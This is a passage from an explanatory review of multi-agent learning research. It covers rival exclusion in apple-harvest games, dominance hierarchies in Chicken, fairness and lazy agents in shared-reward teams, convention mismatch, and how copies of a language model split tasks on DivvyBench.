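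Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target loses harvesting time, and the shooter loses a little time chasing and aiming.

Each agent trains its own network with deep Q-learning (DQN). The network takes in the squares around the agent and estimates how much future reward each of eight actions would bring: four moves, two turns, firing and standing still. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to explore. Each agent sees itself as blue and all the others as red, so it can't tell its rivals apart.

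Perolat and colleagues measured the results in several ways:

- **Efficiency** is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards. It is 1 if all twelve collect the same amount and about 0.08 if one agent takes everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest throughout the episode gives about 500, while a steady harvest that uses up the apples halfway through gives about 250.

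They also tracked "peace", which falls as agents spend more time removed from the game.

### Collapse and recovery

In the first of three stages, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents on a large open map gradually got better at finding apples and stopped using the beam, which seemed to bring them no benefit. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At their lowest, around episode 1,500, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

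The agents then learned to remove rivals, which left more apples for themselves. They first fired the beam when apples were scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to the beam, which reduced the number of agents harvesting at any one time. It takes 40 hits per episode to remove the equivalent of one full-time harvester, so the agents must have fired often. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the agents ended up harvesting much less sustainably.

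*Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainability in this game to the exclusion of rivals rather than voluntary restraint. But exclusion can also make restraint worthwhile. In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents fire. That agent took over a small territory and kept the others out, so it could leave apples to regrow, and it harvested sustainably. The other eleven mostly stripped the rest of the map and collected fewer apples each.

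Agents tend to fire the beam more than is good for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared groups in which different numbers of agents fired it. Late in training, the agents that fired always earned more than those that didn't, so the equilibrium was for everyone to fire. But the average reward was highest when seven agents did not fire.

### One entrance or several

To see whether agents with equal abilities would also form territories, Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the beam and trained them on four maps. Three of the maps had apples in the same places and differed only in their walls. On the fourth, the apples in one of the four regions were packed more closely and grew back faster.

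| Map | Inequality | Early leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **One entrance per region** | higher | faded |
| **One entrance, one richer region** | higher | lasted |
| **Three entrances per region** | lower | none |
| **No inner walls** | lower | none |

Rewards were more unequal where agents could more easily keep others out. Perolat and colleagues give the equality scores only in a chart, so the size of the effect is hard to state. For comparison, if four agents each held one region and earned the same while the other eight got nothing, the equality score would be 0.33.

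To check whether an early lead lasted, the researchers picked the agent that earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its rewards through the rest of training. On both single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up when the regions were equally good, but never did when one region was richer.

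The contrast suggests that being first matters most when there is only one best territory. With four equal regions, an agent that is slower to learn to guard an entrance can still hold a territory as good as the leader's. If the leader holds the only rich region, a later learner may become just as skilled and still earn less. An excluded agent also gets few chances to learn how to use the rich region, much as some El Farol agents stop learning about the bar once they stay at home.

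When one agent's lead fades, another may take over, so rewards can stay unequal. The equality score compares rewards within an episode, so it can't distinguish a permanent leader from a series of temporary ones.

### Later harvest experiments

Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the collapse and recovery with DQN. They then tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly, using only recent experience. The PPO agents depleted the apples and never recovered, even with different settings and prolonged training. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once all the agents harvest greedily, recent experience contains little else to learn from. DQN, by contrast, also reuses older experience. The recovery therefore depends on how the agents learn as well as on the game's incentives.

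Walled regions have since become a standard test. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes a version with two single-entrance rooms. PPO agents that kept their own rewards earned a return of only 71 there, compared with 67 on an open map. When all agents received the same team reward, the returns were 338 with the rooms and 420 on the open map. So single entrances didn't prevent depletion when agents were self-interested. The test differs too much from the 2017 experiment to be a close repeat, though, because apples grow back more slowly and the main training curves come from agents that share one network. In tests by Tessera and colleagues, sharing a network made it harder for agents to take different roles.

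The walls limited the damage a single greedy agent could do. In Guo and colleagues' open map, one greedy agent was enough to severely reduce the returns of agents that had learned to leave apples unpicked. With two rooms, it took more than one greedy agent, because an agent that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found extreme inequality without any agent removing its rivals. Their seven PPO agents have separate networks and can fire a beam that deducts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's but leaves both in the game. When the agents cared only about their own rewards, they collected 211 in total, split almost equally at about 30 each, with 28 for the poorest. When each agent also gained from the others' rewards, the total rose to 657, but one agent took about 560. The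 other six averaged about 16, roughly half what they had earned before.

That gives a Gini coefficient of at least 0.71. The study doesn't establish why one agent took so much, but agents that benefit from another's harvest may have less reason to compete for the apples themselves. Concern for others can therefore increase both the group's total and its inequality. Penalising inequality directly can also fail with this beam. Agents that disliked earning less than others almost stopped harvesting or fined one another, and the total fell to −1,935.

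A larger harvest can still be divided evenly. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports that in a similar game for language-model agents, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return and one of the most even distributions. Mohamed and colleagues ran a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward. This raised the total from 211 to 302 and the poorest agent's share from 28 to 31, so even purely self-interested agents can do better with different training settings.

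None of these studies repeated the map comparison with separate DQN learners, so the evidence that easier exclusion causes more inequality still comes mainly from the 2017 experiment.

### Chicken with familiar opponents

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied conflict without territory. Their game, Chicken Coop, has six agents. In each episode, the game pairs them at random, and each pair plays one round of Chicken. An agent can play hawk, which means holding out for the better payoff, or dove, which means yielding. Its own payoffs are:

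| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays dove** | 0 | −2 |
| **Agent plays hawk** | 5 | −10 |

An agent's only input is a number that identifies its opponent. It has no record of earlier rounds, so whatever it has learned about a particular opponent is stored in its network. Each agent has its own network, which PPO updates after every 512 episodes. Each pair meets about 100 times between updates.

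Learning pushes one agent in each pair towards hawk and the other towards dove, for the same reason that it separates entrants from non-entrants in the market game.

Rachum and colleagues measure an agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent by how often it plays hawk against that opponent. The difference between two agents' aggressiveness towards each other is their "rapport". If it exceeds 0.55, the more aggressive agent is dominant. For example, if agent 2 plays hawk against agent 5 in 90% of their meetings and agent 5 does so in 10%, their rapport is 0.8 and agent 2 dominates. The hierarchy records which agent is dominant in each of the 15 pairs.

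### Who ends up on top

The researchers trained 300 populations, which produced 248 different hierarchies. Even the most common ones appeared in only three populations each. All but 17 of the 248 were linear, with one agent dominating all the others, the next dominating all but the first, and so on. The other 17 contained cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

If the 15 relationships formed independently, linear hierarchies would be rare. Only 720 of the 32,768 possible combinations of who dominates whom, about 2%, are linear. Something must therefore link an agent's relationships with different opponents. This is probably because the agent uses the same network against all of them, so learning to play hawk against one can make it more aggressive towards the rest. Biologists describe a similar "winner effect" in animals.

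The variety of rankings also suggests that an agent's number gave it no built-in advantage and that reaching the top was a matter of luck. If each of the 17 cyclic hierarchies appeared only once, the other 283 populations had linear ones. Drawing 283 times at random from the 720 possible linear rankings would produce about 234 different ones on average, close to the 231 found in the experiment.

### Comparison with hens and mice

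Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with 14 groups of four hens, which other researchers had observed for two days. Both agents and hens tended to keep their positions, whether high or low. The comparison was only visual, and the only agent populations it included were those with linear hierarchies.

The researchers also compared 30 populations of 12 agents with 20 groups of 12 male mice. In both, the top- and bottom-ranked individuals were the least likely to be part of a cycle. However, the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice, which weakens the evidence for a shared mechanism.

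Cycles could also affect the top and bottom ranks least if they fell at random positions, because fewer positions include those ranks. The smallest possible cycle has three members, which fill three neighbouring ranks. In a group of 12, such a cycle could occupy ten positions. Only one includes the top rank and only one includes the bottom rank, while three include any given rank near the middle.

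No one appears to have directly repeated the Chicken Coop experiment by late 2026. Rachum and colleagues note that an earlier model by Olof Leimar, which combined simpler reinforcement learners with simulated evolution, gave similar results. Artificial agents do not always form rankings, however. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that language models formed them only under specific conditions.

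### How new agents learn their rank

A hierarchy can persist after most of its original members are replaced. Rachum and colleagues placed some experienced agents in groups with untrained agents, with six numbered places in each group, and then trained the newcomers. They measured how often the relationships between newcomers matched those between the agents who had previously held the same numbers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

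Newcomers can learn the old hierarchy without having seen it, from how experienced agents treat them. An experienced agent plays hawk against opponents with the numbers of agents it used to dominate, and dove against those with the numbers of agents that used to dominate it. A newcomer with a formerly high-ranking number therefore meets more doves and learns to be aggressive, while one with a low-ranking number learns to yield. The newcomers can then carry these habits into their meetings with each other.

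This explanation roughly predicts the observed match. An experienced agent treats two newcomers differently, and so can teach them different habits, only if its rank falls between the old ranks of their numbers. With two experienced agents chosen at random, at least one falls between a given pair of newcomers half the time. If those pairs always reproduced the old relationship and the other pairs settled at random, the average match would be 75%.

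Luck decides the hierarchy in the first population. Agents that join later inherit the rank associated with their number, whatever their starting strategy, so a newcomer can rank low largely because of its number.

### Blocked access and learned expectations

In the harvest game, an early lead changes what other agents can reach. An agent outside a guarded region may know how to harvest the apples there but be unable to reach them. The owner doesn't need to recognise individual intruders, because the beam works on all of them. When a region has more entrances, intruders are harder to exclude and inequality shrinks.

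In Chicken Coop, every agent can always choose either action, and the payoffs never change. A subordinate yields because it has learned that a particular opponent will play hawk. If it also plays hawk, it will probably get −10 instead of −2. Its network therefore favours yielding, which makes hawk the best choice for the dominant agent.

The hierarchy depends on agents recognising their opponents. Rachum and colleagues tested this by randomly replacing the number that identified an agent's opponent, at varying frequencies. The less accurately agents could identify one another, the lower their rapport and the weaker the hierarchy. Hiding identities would not open up a territory in the harvest game, where rivals already look alike.

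### Does rank help the agent at the bottom?

A hierarchy in Chicken Coop removes nearly all costly clashes between hawks. In a perfectly stable linear hierarchy, the payoffs imply the following average rewards per meeting:

| Opponents dominated | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2.0 |

The six agents average 1.5, the most they can achieve, because a hawk and a dove together get 3 while any other pair gets 0 or less. In the symmetric equilibrium, every agent plays hawk with probability 5/13, or about 38%, and has an expected payoff of −0.77. Two hawks clash in about 15% of meetings. The hierarchy leaves five agents better off than this equilibrium does, although the fifth gains very little. The bottom agent is worse off, and does slightly worse than the −1.75 each agent would get if everyone chose at random.

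An agent at the bottom of a linear hierarchy does worse than it would in the symmetric equilibrium, and a larger penalty for fighting wouldn't change this. In the symmetric equilibrium, an agent that always plays dove does as well as one that mixes hawk and dove, and its opponents sometimes yield too. The bottom agent also plays dove, but nobody yields to it. If the penalty for a clash were 100 instead of 10, agents in the symmetric equilibrium would play hawk only about 5% of the time and expect about −0.10, while the bottom agent would still get −2. The bottom agent benefits from rank only if the alternative is much more fighting than in the symmetric equilibrium.

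Recognition also makes the bottom position worse. If agents couldn't tell opponents apart, they could still settle into unequal roles, with two always playing hawk and four always playing dove, and no agent would gain by switching alone. The hawks would average 2 and the doves −0.8, whereas the bottom agent in a linear hierarchy averages −2. But the group as a whole would do worse, because the two hawks would clash whenever they met.

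The bottom agent does badly because it yields to everyone, but the agents could avoid fights without any of them doing so. In a hierarchy with enough cycles, three agents could each dominate three others and earn 2.2, while the remaining three each dominated two and earned 0.8. Everyone would do better than in the symmetric equilibrium, and the total would be the same as in a linear hierarchy. This arrangement would be just as stable against any single agent changing its strategy, but cycles of any kind were rare in the experiment.

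Losses at the bottom would also matter less if ranks changed. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, Rachum and colleagues saw agents hold one rank for a while and then move to another. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes an even more temporary ranking among initially identical agents that predict changes on a shared canvas. The agents that predict best attract imitators, but lose their lead when something unexpected happens elsewhere on the canvas. In Chicken Coop, an agent that spent equal time in every rank would average 1.5 per meeting, minus any losses from fights while the ranks were changing.

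## Teams with one shared reward

Agents that share one team reward always earn the same amount, but they can still differ in how much work they do and in individual success, such as which agent makes a catch. The people they serve may also benefit unequally.

In an example from Emmons and colleagues, two robots reach a resource that only one of them can use. The resource is worth 6 to a robot with a high need and 4 to one with a low need. Both levels are equally likely, and neither robot knows the other's need. If both robots are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, that robot takes it, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. The team reward is the sum of what the two robots get.

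If both robots use the same strategy, the best one is to be aggressive one time in six when need is high, and cautious otherwise. With these payoffs, the team then averages 5.04. (Emmons and colleagues give 4.28, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) Giving one robot priority raises the average to 5.25. That robot is aggressive whenever its need is high, and the other is always cautious.

Suppose each robot fetches the resource for a different person. Under the common strategy, each person gets 2.52 on average. Under the priority rule, one gets 4.00 and the other 1.25, so the team reward rises by 4% but one person gets about half as much as under the common strategy.

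Work can be divided just as unequally. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, trained three agents to resuscitate a simulated patient, with a shared reward for each completed step. They measured workloads with Jain's index, which is 1 when all three do the same amount and 1/3 when one does everything. Without a fairness rule, the index averaged 0.33, so one agent did nearly all the work. The agents had different skills, so chance alone may not explain the split. But the team could succeed without it. When the researchers required a more even workload, the index rose to 0.93 and the success rate was 86%, compared with 83% before.

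### Who makes the catch

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021) studied individual success in a chase where three pursuers try to catch an evader. At each step, every pursuer sees everyone's position and heading, then picks a direction and moves that way at full speed. The evader follows a fixed rule that steers it away from the pursuers, especially the nearest ones. The reward is 50 for a catch and −0.1 for each step without one.

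The evader always moves at a speed of 1.0, while the pursuers' speed falls from 1.2 to 0.4 over 125,000 training episodes. Grupen and colleagues treat speed as a measure of skill. A pursuer that is faster than the evader can catch it alone, but a pursuer at 1.0 or below can't catch it just by chasing it directly.

Each pursuer trained its own network. In one version of the experiment, only the pursuer that made the catch got the reward, and the pursuers did badly once they lost their speed advantage. In the other, all three received the sum of the individual rewards, and they kept catching the evader even at half its speed.

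The pursuers with a shared reward succeeded by taking different roles. Two of them herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the catches. None of the three had a built-in advantage, so which one became the catcher depended on how training happened to go. Because the team earned the same reward whoever made the catch, nothing in training pushed the pursuers to even out their roles once those roles worked.

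Under individual rewards, catches also became more uneven at speeds between 0.9 and 0.6, but for a different reason. Only one pursuer kept making catches and earning rewards. The others had no successes to learn from, so they drifted away from chasing and lost the ability to catch anything, much like the El Farol agents that stop going to the bar. An uneven record of catches therefore doesn't prove that the pursuers have divided the work usefully.

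### A measure of team fairness

Grupen and colleagues call a team fair if an agent's identity provides no information about its individual success. They write this as:

I(*R*; *Z*) = 0

*R* is the distribution of rewards credited to individual agents, which here records who made each catch. *Z* is the agent's identity, or any other trait that shouldn't matter. *I* stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one of the two reveals about the other. A team is approximately fair if this amount is below some small limit.

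To calculate a score, they compare the entropy of the catches, which measures how unpredictable the catcher is, with the entropy of an even split. If *p*ᵢ is pursuer *i*'s share of the catches, the gap in bits is:

score = log₂ 3 + sum of *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The score is 0 if each pursuer makes a third of the catches and about 1.58 if one makes them all. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.66.

The score ignores effort, so a shepherd that works as hard as the catcher gets no credit. It also rates a team that never catches anything as perfectly fair. Grupen and colleagues use this to explain why unfairness was low at speeds below 0.9 even for pursuers with no fairness rule. But those pursuers maintained their catch rate down to a speed of 0.5, so failure to make catches probably doesn't fully explain the low unfairness. The slower teams may have shared their catches more evenly than the description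 of fixed roles suggests.

### Swapping places, swapping actions

To make the team fair, Grupen and colleagues require each pursuer's action to depend on where it is and not on which pursuer it is. If two pursuers swap places, they must also swap actions. Mathematicians call this property equivariance:

π(σ · *s*) = σ · π(*s*)

Here *s* is the state of the game, π is the rule that gives the whole team's actions, and σ is any reshuffling of the pursuers. Reshuffling the pursuers and then choosing actions gives the same result as choosing actions and then reshuffling those actions in the same way.

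The strict version of the method, Fair-E, gives all the pursuers the same network parameters. The proof that this makes them fair has three steps:

1. Because the parameters are the same, pursuers that swap places also swap actions.
2. Because the pursuers are physically identical, the swapped episode then unfolds just as the original would have, with the names exchanged.
3. If swapped starting positions are equally likely, every episode in which the first pursuer makes the catch has an equally likely counterpart in which the second does. Identity therefore reveals nothing about success.

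The guarantee fails if one pursuer always starts closer to the evader. It also fails if the network receives each agent's number as an input, as in one version of Tessera and colleagues' experiment, because the network can then treat the agents differently. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that agents with a common reward need not be of the same type. They count two agents as the same type only if some relabelling that exchanges them also exchanges their expected rewards for all team strategies and in all situations.

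Equivariance makes the agents equal over many episodes, but in any single episode one pursuer may still do all the catching because of where it started.

### What fairness costs

Fair-E spread the catches almost evenly, but once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9, its catch rate fell much more steeply than that of pursuers with separate networks. Grupen and colleagues argue that slow pursuers need to take on roles and that Fair-E prevents this.

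Equivariance rules out only roles tied to identity. Roles could still depend on position, with the pursuer nearest the evader always the catcher and the other two shepherding. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) found that the advantage of separate networks disappeared in their experiments when agents could observe more, because agents with identical networks could then act differently in different situations. Fair-E's poor results at low speeds may therefore be due more to what its pursuers failed to learn than to any limit set by equivariance.

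The softer version, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own network but adds a penalty for acting differently from its teammates in the same state. For two pursuers whose networks choose headings *a* and *b*, the penalty is 1 − cos(*a* − *b*). It is 0 for the same heading, 1 for headings at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The cosine treats headings of 359° and 1° as nearly identical, which an ordinary difference would not. A weight, λ, sets how much the penalty counts against the team reward. (Other methods add fairness terms to agents' individual rewards, as *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes.)

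With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the pursuers maintained their catch rate at speeds as low as 0.7 while giving up only a little fairness. With λ at 0.9 they did no better than under Fair-E, and at 1.0 they did worse. Across all settings, fairness reduced the catch rate little or not at all at speeds of 0.8 and above, and increasingly at lower speeds. Grupen and colleagues tested each setting in 100 episodes for each of five training runs. They report the trade-off only in charts, so its exact size is hard to state.

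How much reward a team loses by being fair should also depend on how the team reward combines the agents' efforts. Amir and colleagues study this with agents that divide their effort among several tasks. Suppose two agents have two tasks, and the team reward is the average of the two task scores. If a task's score is the larger of the two efforts, agents that specialise in different tasks earn 1, while agents that divide their effort in the same way earn at most 0.5. If the score is the average effort, both teams earn 0.5, so specialising gains nothing. In general, different roles help when concentrated effort gives a task a higher score than the same total effort spread evenly over the agents.

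### Lazy agents

In other teams, some agents barely contribute, unlike shepherds, who do essential work without making the catch. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned to do something useful, a second agent that tries new actions tends to get in its way and lower the team reward, so the second agent learns to stay idle.

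One example is a football team of two players whose reward is the number of goals the team scores. Suppose the better player scores with 60% of its shots and the weaker one with 20%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of leaving the shot to its partner, the team scores 0.4 fewer goals on average. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice that might have closed the gap. Holding back is the right choice for the team at each point, even if two good scorers would do better in the long run.

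An agent that learns only from the team reward also can't easily tell which results were its own doing. Sunehag and colleagues therefore train the agents to predict the team's future reward as a sum of separate parts:

team value = value from agent 1's observation and action + value from agent 2's observation and action

One way to reduce idleness is to split the team's value into a part for each agent. Each agent then chooses the action that makes its own part largest, which gives it a clearer signal about its own contribution. Splitting the value isn't always enough. In a fetching game with a single corridor, an agent still stayed idle when the agents didn't share network weights. Sharing weights helps because an idle agent then acquires what the active one has learned. Where the task needs specialised roles, the shared network can take a role identifier as an input.

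A lazy agent can go unnoticed because it gets the same reward as its teammates. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) describes a successful episode of a warehouse task in which one agent carried almost no boxes. According to the paper, such an agent would be useless on another team.

Language-model agents can be lazy too. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and the other carries out the reasoning. Both agents run on the same model with different instructions, and the only reward is for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often left its step blank or copied the planner, and the pair's score on a standard test fell from 75.0 to 74.4. An instruction to avoid trivial responses raised the score to 75.6, and a revised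 training method raised it to 78.4.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the laziness to a formula that divides each turn's effect on learning by the total number of turns. Each turn in a correct two-turn solution therefore gets about twice as much reinforcement as each turn in a four-turn one. Exchanges with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so the formula favors them when they succeed. However, it also increases the effect of short failures, which should discourage them. Zhang and colleagues state the opposite, but this doesn't follow from the formula. Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't end it, so the formula is at most part of the cause.

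### When a common strategy is stable

Training one network for all the agents means searching for the best strategy they can share. Any local optimum this search reaches is a Nash equilibrium, by the theorem of Emmons and colleagues mentioned earlier.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agents' shared strategy is a local optimum, but one agent could raise the team reward by switching to some action. Now let every agent shift a tiny probability to that action. With ten agents and a shift of 0.1%, exactly one agent changes its choice about 1% of the time, which is about 220 times as likely as two or more changing at once. Several simultaneous changes might greatly reduce the reward, but if the shift is small enough, they are too rare to outweigh the gain from single changes. The shift would then raise the team reward, so the original strategy can't have been a local optimum.

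Improving such a team therefore requires retraining at least two members together. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Grupen and colleagues' pursuers, because it requires agents that can shift a small amount of probability to a single action, and the pursuers choose exact headings from a continuous range.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose each group in the earlier taxi example is so large that it needs both taxis. The team earns 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 if they split up. Choosing by coin toss is still a Nash equilibrium, but it earns only 0.5 on average, the lowest of any single strategy that both taxis could use.

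Emmons and colleagues also proved that, except in games with certain ties between payoffs, a locally optimal common strategy is stable against small joint changes only if it involves no randomness. When agents randomize between equally good options, a slight change by one agent can make one option better for another, as with the two taxis that toss coins. A deterministic common strategy doesn't rely on options being equally good, so the ten robots in the earlier example keep choosing the same action.

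Emmons and colleagues measured how often common strategies are unstable by generating games with two to five agents and two to five options. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best common strategy they found was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the game's size. When agents always got the highest payoffs by choosing the same option, the best common strategy they found was never mixed.

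Agents that leave an unstable strategy won't necessarily find good roles. Emmons and colleagues changed the payoffs in the unstable random games by tiny amounts, chosen to do the most harm, then let every agent switch at once to its best reply. The team's expected reward fell by 56% to 90% on average. In the taxi example, if both taxis come to see the trip home as very slightly better, both drive there, and the team earns 1 instead of the 1.5 it expected from coin tosses. Copies of the same language model can have similar trouble choosing different tasks.

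### Partners that learned different conventions

A team that has found good roles may still work well only with its own members. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose left or right. They get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. One pair may learn always to go left and another always to go right, and both pairs score 1 every time. If an agent from the first pair plays with one from the second, they score −1 every time. When both conventions are equally common, agents from separately trained pairs average 0.

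Roles cause the same problem. Suppose that in one training run the first taxi learns to take people home and the second learns to take people to work, while in another run they learn the reverse. Both teams earn 2. If we pair the first taxi from one run with the second from the other, each still does what worked in training, but both drive to the same group and earn 1.

An earlier method called other-play tries to prevent this by randomly relabelling the agents' actions and observations during training. An agent can then succeed only with strategies that work whichever labels its partner uses. In an example from Muglich and colleagues, two agents try to pull the same one of three identical levers in each of two rounds. They choose at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat the choice, and if they don't, both move to the lever that neither has pulled. They always match in the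 second round, so they average 1⅓ matches per game.

This doesn't work with two levers. A pair that has matched can match again if both repeat their choice or if both switch. Neither rule depends on the labels, so separately trained agents may still learn different rules. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that their method also fails with two levers, although the task is essentially a two-round version of the left/right game.

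Other-play also requires someone to list the game's symmetries in advance. Muglich and colleagues' agents instead learn a broader set of relabellings, which turn one highly successful strategy into another even if they change the game's rules. Each agent first trains several teams and searches for relabellings that preserve their scores. It then trains a new team to cope with partners whose strategies have been relabelled in these ways.

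They tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can score up to 25:

| Training method | Average score with own partner | Average score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| **Other-play with all 120 known symmetries** | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| **Other-play with 11 learned relabellings** | 23.74 | 21.64 |

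The learned relabellings nearly close the gap with almost no loss in performance. By these averages, they are worth using even if only 2% of an agent's games are with separately trained partners. But the partners must all use the same training method, so the results don't show how well the agents would play with people or with agents trained in other ways.

In one layout of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, the method raised the average score with separately trained partners from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the average with an agent's own partner from 162 to 28. Ordinary training would give a higher overall average in that layout unless more than about 94% of games were with separately trained partners.

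## Language-model agents dividing up tasks

Copies of one language model have learned the same conventions, whereas separately trained partners can clash because theirs differ. Shared conventions help the copies when they have to do the same thing but hinder them when they have to do different things.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so two copies that receive the same text write the same answer. If that answer is to pick up the red ball, both reach for it and neither gets it. Both then receive the same account of the failure and change their plans in the same way. Better reasoning doesn't help, because both copies still reach the same conclusion.

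### Two copies and eight targets

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, built a test of this problem called DivvyBench. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, which are coloured balls on a table, areas to survey from the air or places to search in a house. At each step, both agents choose a target at the same time, without exchanging messages. There are three versions:

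- **Competitive:** an agent takes a target only if the other agent chooses a different one.
- **Cooperative:** the agents take a target only if both choose it in the same step.
- **Mixed:** some targets are competitive and others cooperative.

The team succeeds only if it takes all eight targets in time. The main model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues changed only the words that identify each agent. The table shows how often teams succeeded at temperature 0, with 150 attempts for each figure.

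| How the prompt identifies the agents | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical descriptions** | 0.7% | 100% | 8.0% |
| **"A0" and "A1"** | 92.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| **"Leader" and "Follower"** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 0.7% success rate is one success in 150 attempts. The agents with identical descriptions took at least one target in about a fifth of their competitive steps, which perfectly identical agents could not do. Running a model can introduce tiny numerical differences even at temperature 0, and these may occasionally have made the copies act differently.

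The labels worked only with instructions for using them. Before choosing, each agent had to write down whether the roles already divided the work, and whether each target needed the agents together, apart or in sequence. Both copies then tended to list the targets in the same order, and the labels determined which agent took which target. For example, the leader might take the first and the follower the second. Without these instructions, agents labelled as leader and follower completed no competitive episodes with the coloured balls at temperature 0, because nothing connected the labels to particular balls.

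These roles divide the work, but the leader gets no more than the follower. DivvyBench scores only the team, and when a team finishes in the minimum of four steps, each agent has taken four targets.

### Could the agents just choose at random?

Chance can also lead identical agents into different roles, but raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, helped little here. When the agents had identical descriptions, competitive success rose from 0.7% to only 12.7% at a temperature of 0.7 and 11.3% at 1.0. Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness can't replace a real difference between the agents.

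They support this with a proof about agents that choose independently from the same probabilities. With eight targets left, two such agents choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time, and they reach this limit by choosing evenly. The limit falls to 5/6 with six targets left, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two. The chance of finishing in four steps without a collision is therefore at most:

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27

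But the agents have ten steps, so they can collide six times and still finish. Two agents that chose uniformly at random among the remaining targets would finish within ten steps in about 98% of runs. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the copies failed. They must have kept favoring the same few targets even at a temperature of 1.0, which varies what the model writes but evidently doesn't make it choose evenly.

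Choosing at random would work badly in the cooperative version, where two agents choosing evenly among eight targets match only one time in eight. To do well in both versions, an agent would have to recognise which kind of target it faced and randomise only over the competitive ones. The agents wouldn't need labels for this, but they would need a source of randomness that differs between copies.

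Predicting the other agent's choice doesn't solve the problem either. Yuan and colleagues tested agents that first make this prediction and then respond to it. At a temperature of 0.7, with leader and follower labels, these agents succeeded in 73% of competitive episodes, less often than random choice would. Their predictions were right over 90% of the time in the cooperative version but only about 30% of the time in the competitive one. An agent that expects its copy to take the red ball will choose the blue one. If the copy reasons the same way, it also chooses blue, so both predictions are wrong and the agents collide.

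### Small differences in the input

Agents that seem identical may receive slightly different inputs. Yuan and colleagues tested this by showing two agents the same targets but reversing the order for one of them. They told both agents that the orders might differ.

For agents that simply reasoned about the scene and took the most useful action, competitive success rose from 41% to 95%, while cooperative success fell from 97% to zero. Both changes happened because each agent tended to choose a target near the top of its own list, so the agents started from opposite ends.

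Running one of these agents on Gemma-4-26B instead of Qwen had a much smaller effect, raising competitive success only to 53%. Different models often default to the same obvious target. Whether copies separate without help still depends on the model, and two copies of GPT-OSS-20B with the same simple approach succeeded in 93% of competitive episodes. The largest model tested had only 35 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest current models, but the argument about identical inputs at temperature 0 applies to a model of any size.

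The result with the reversed list makes it harder to claim that identical agents have developed roles on their own. A difference as small as the order of a list can produce a nearly perfect division of labour, and someone who compares only the agents' models and instructions could easily miss that difference.

### What it costs to have no roles

Choosing targets at random works well in DivvyBench because there are four times as many targets as agents at the start, and the agents can try again after a collision. It works much worse when there are only as many targets as agents and each agent gets one attempt. The lane game from Lee and colleagues has both of these conditions, and an agent's chance of a collision in it rises towards 63% as the team grows.

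That figure follows from *N* agents choosing evenly at random among *N* lanes. Once an agent has picked a lane, each of the others misses that lane with probability 1 − 1/*N*. There are *N* − 1 others, and they choose independently, so:

chance of a collision = 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^(*N* − 1)

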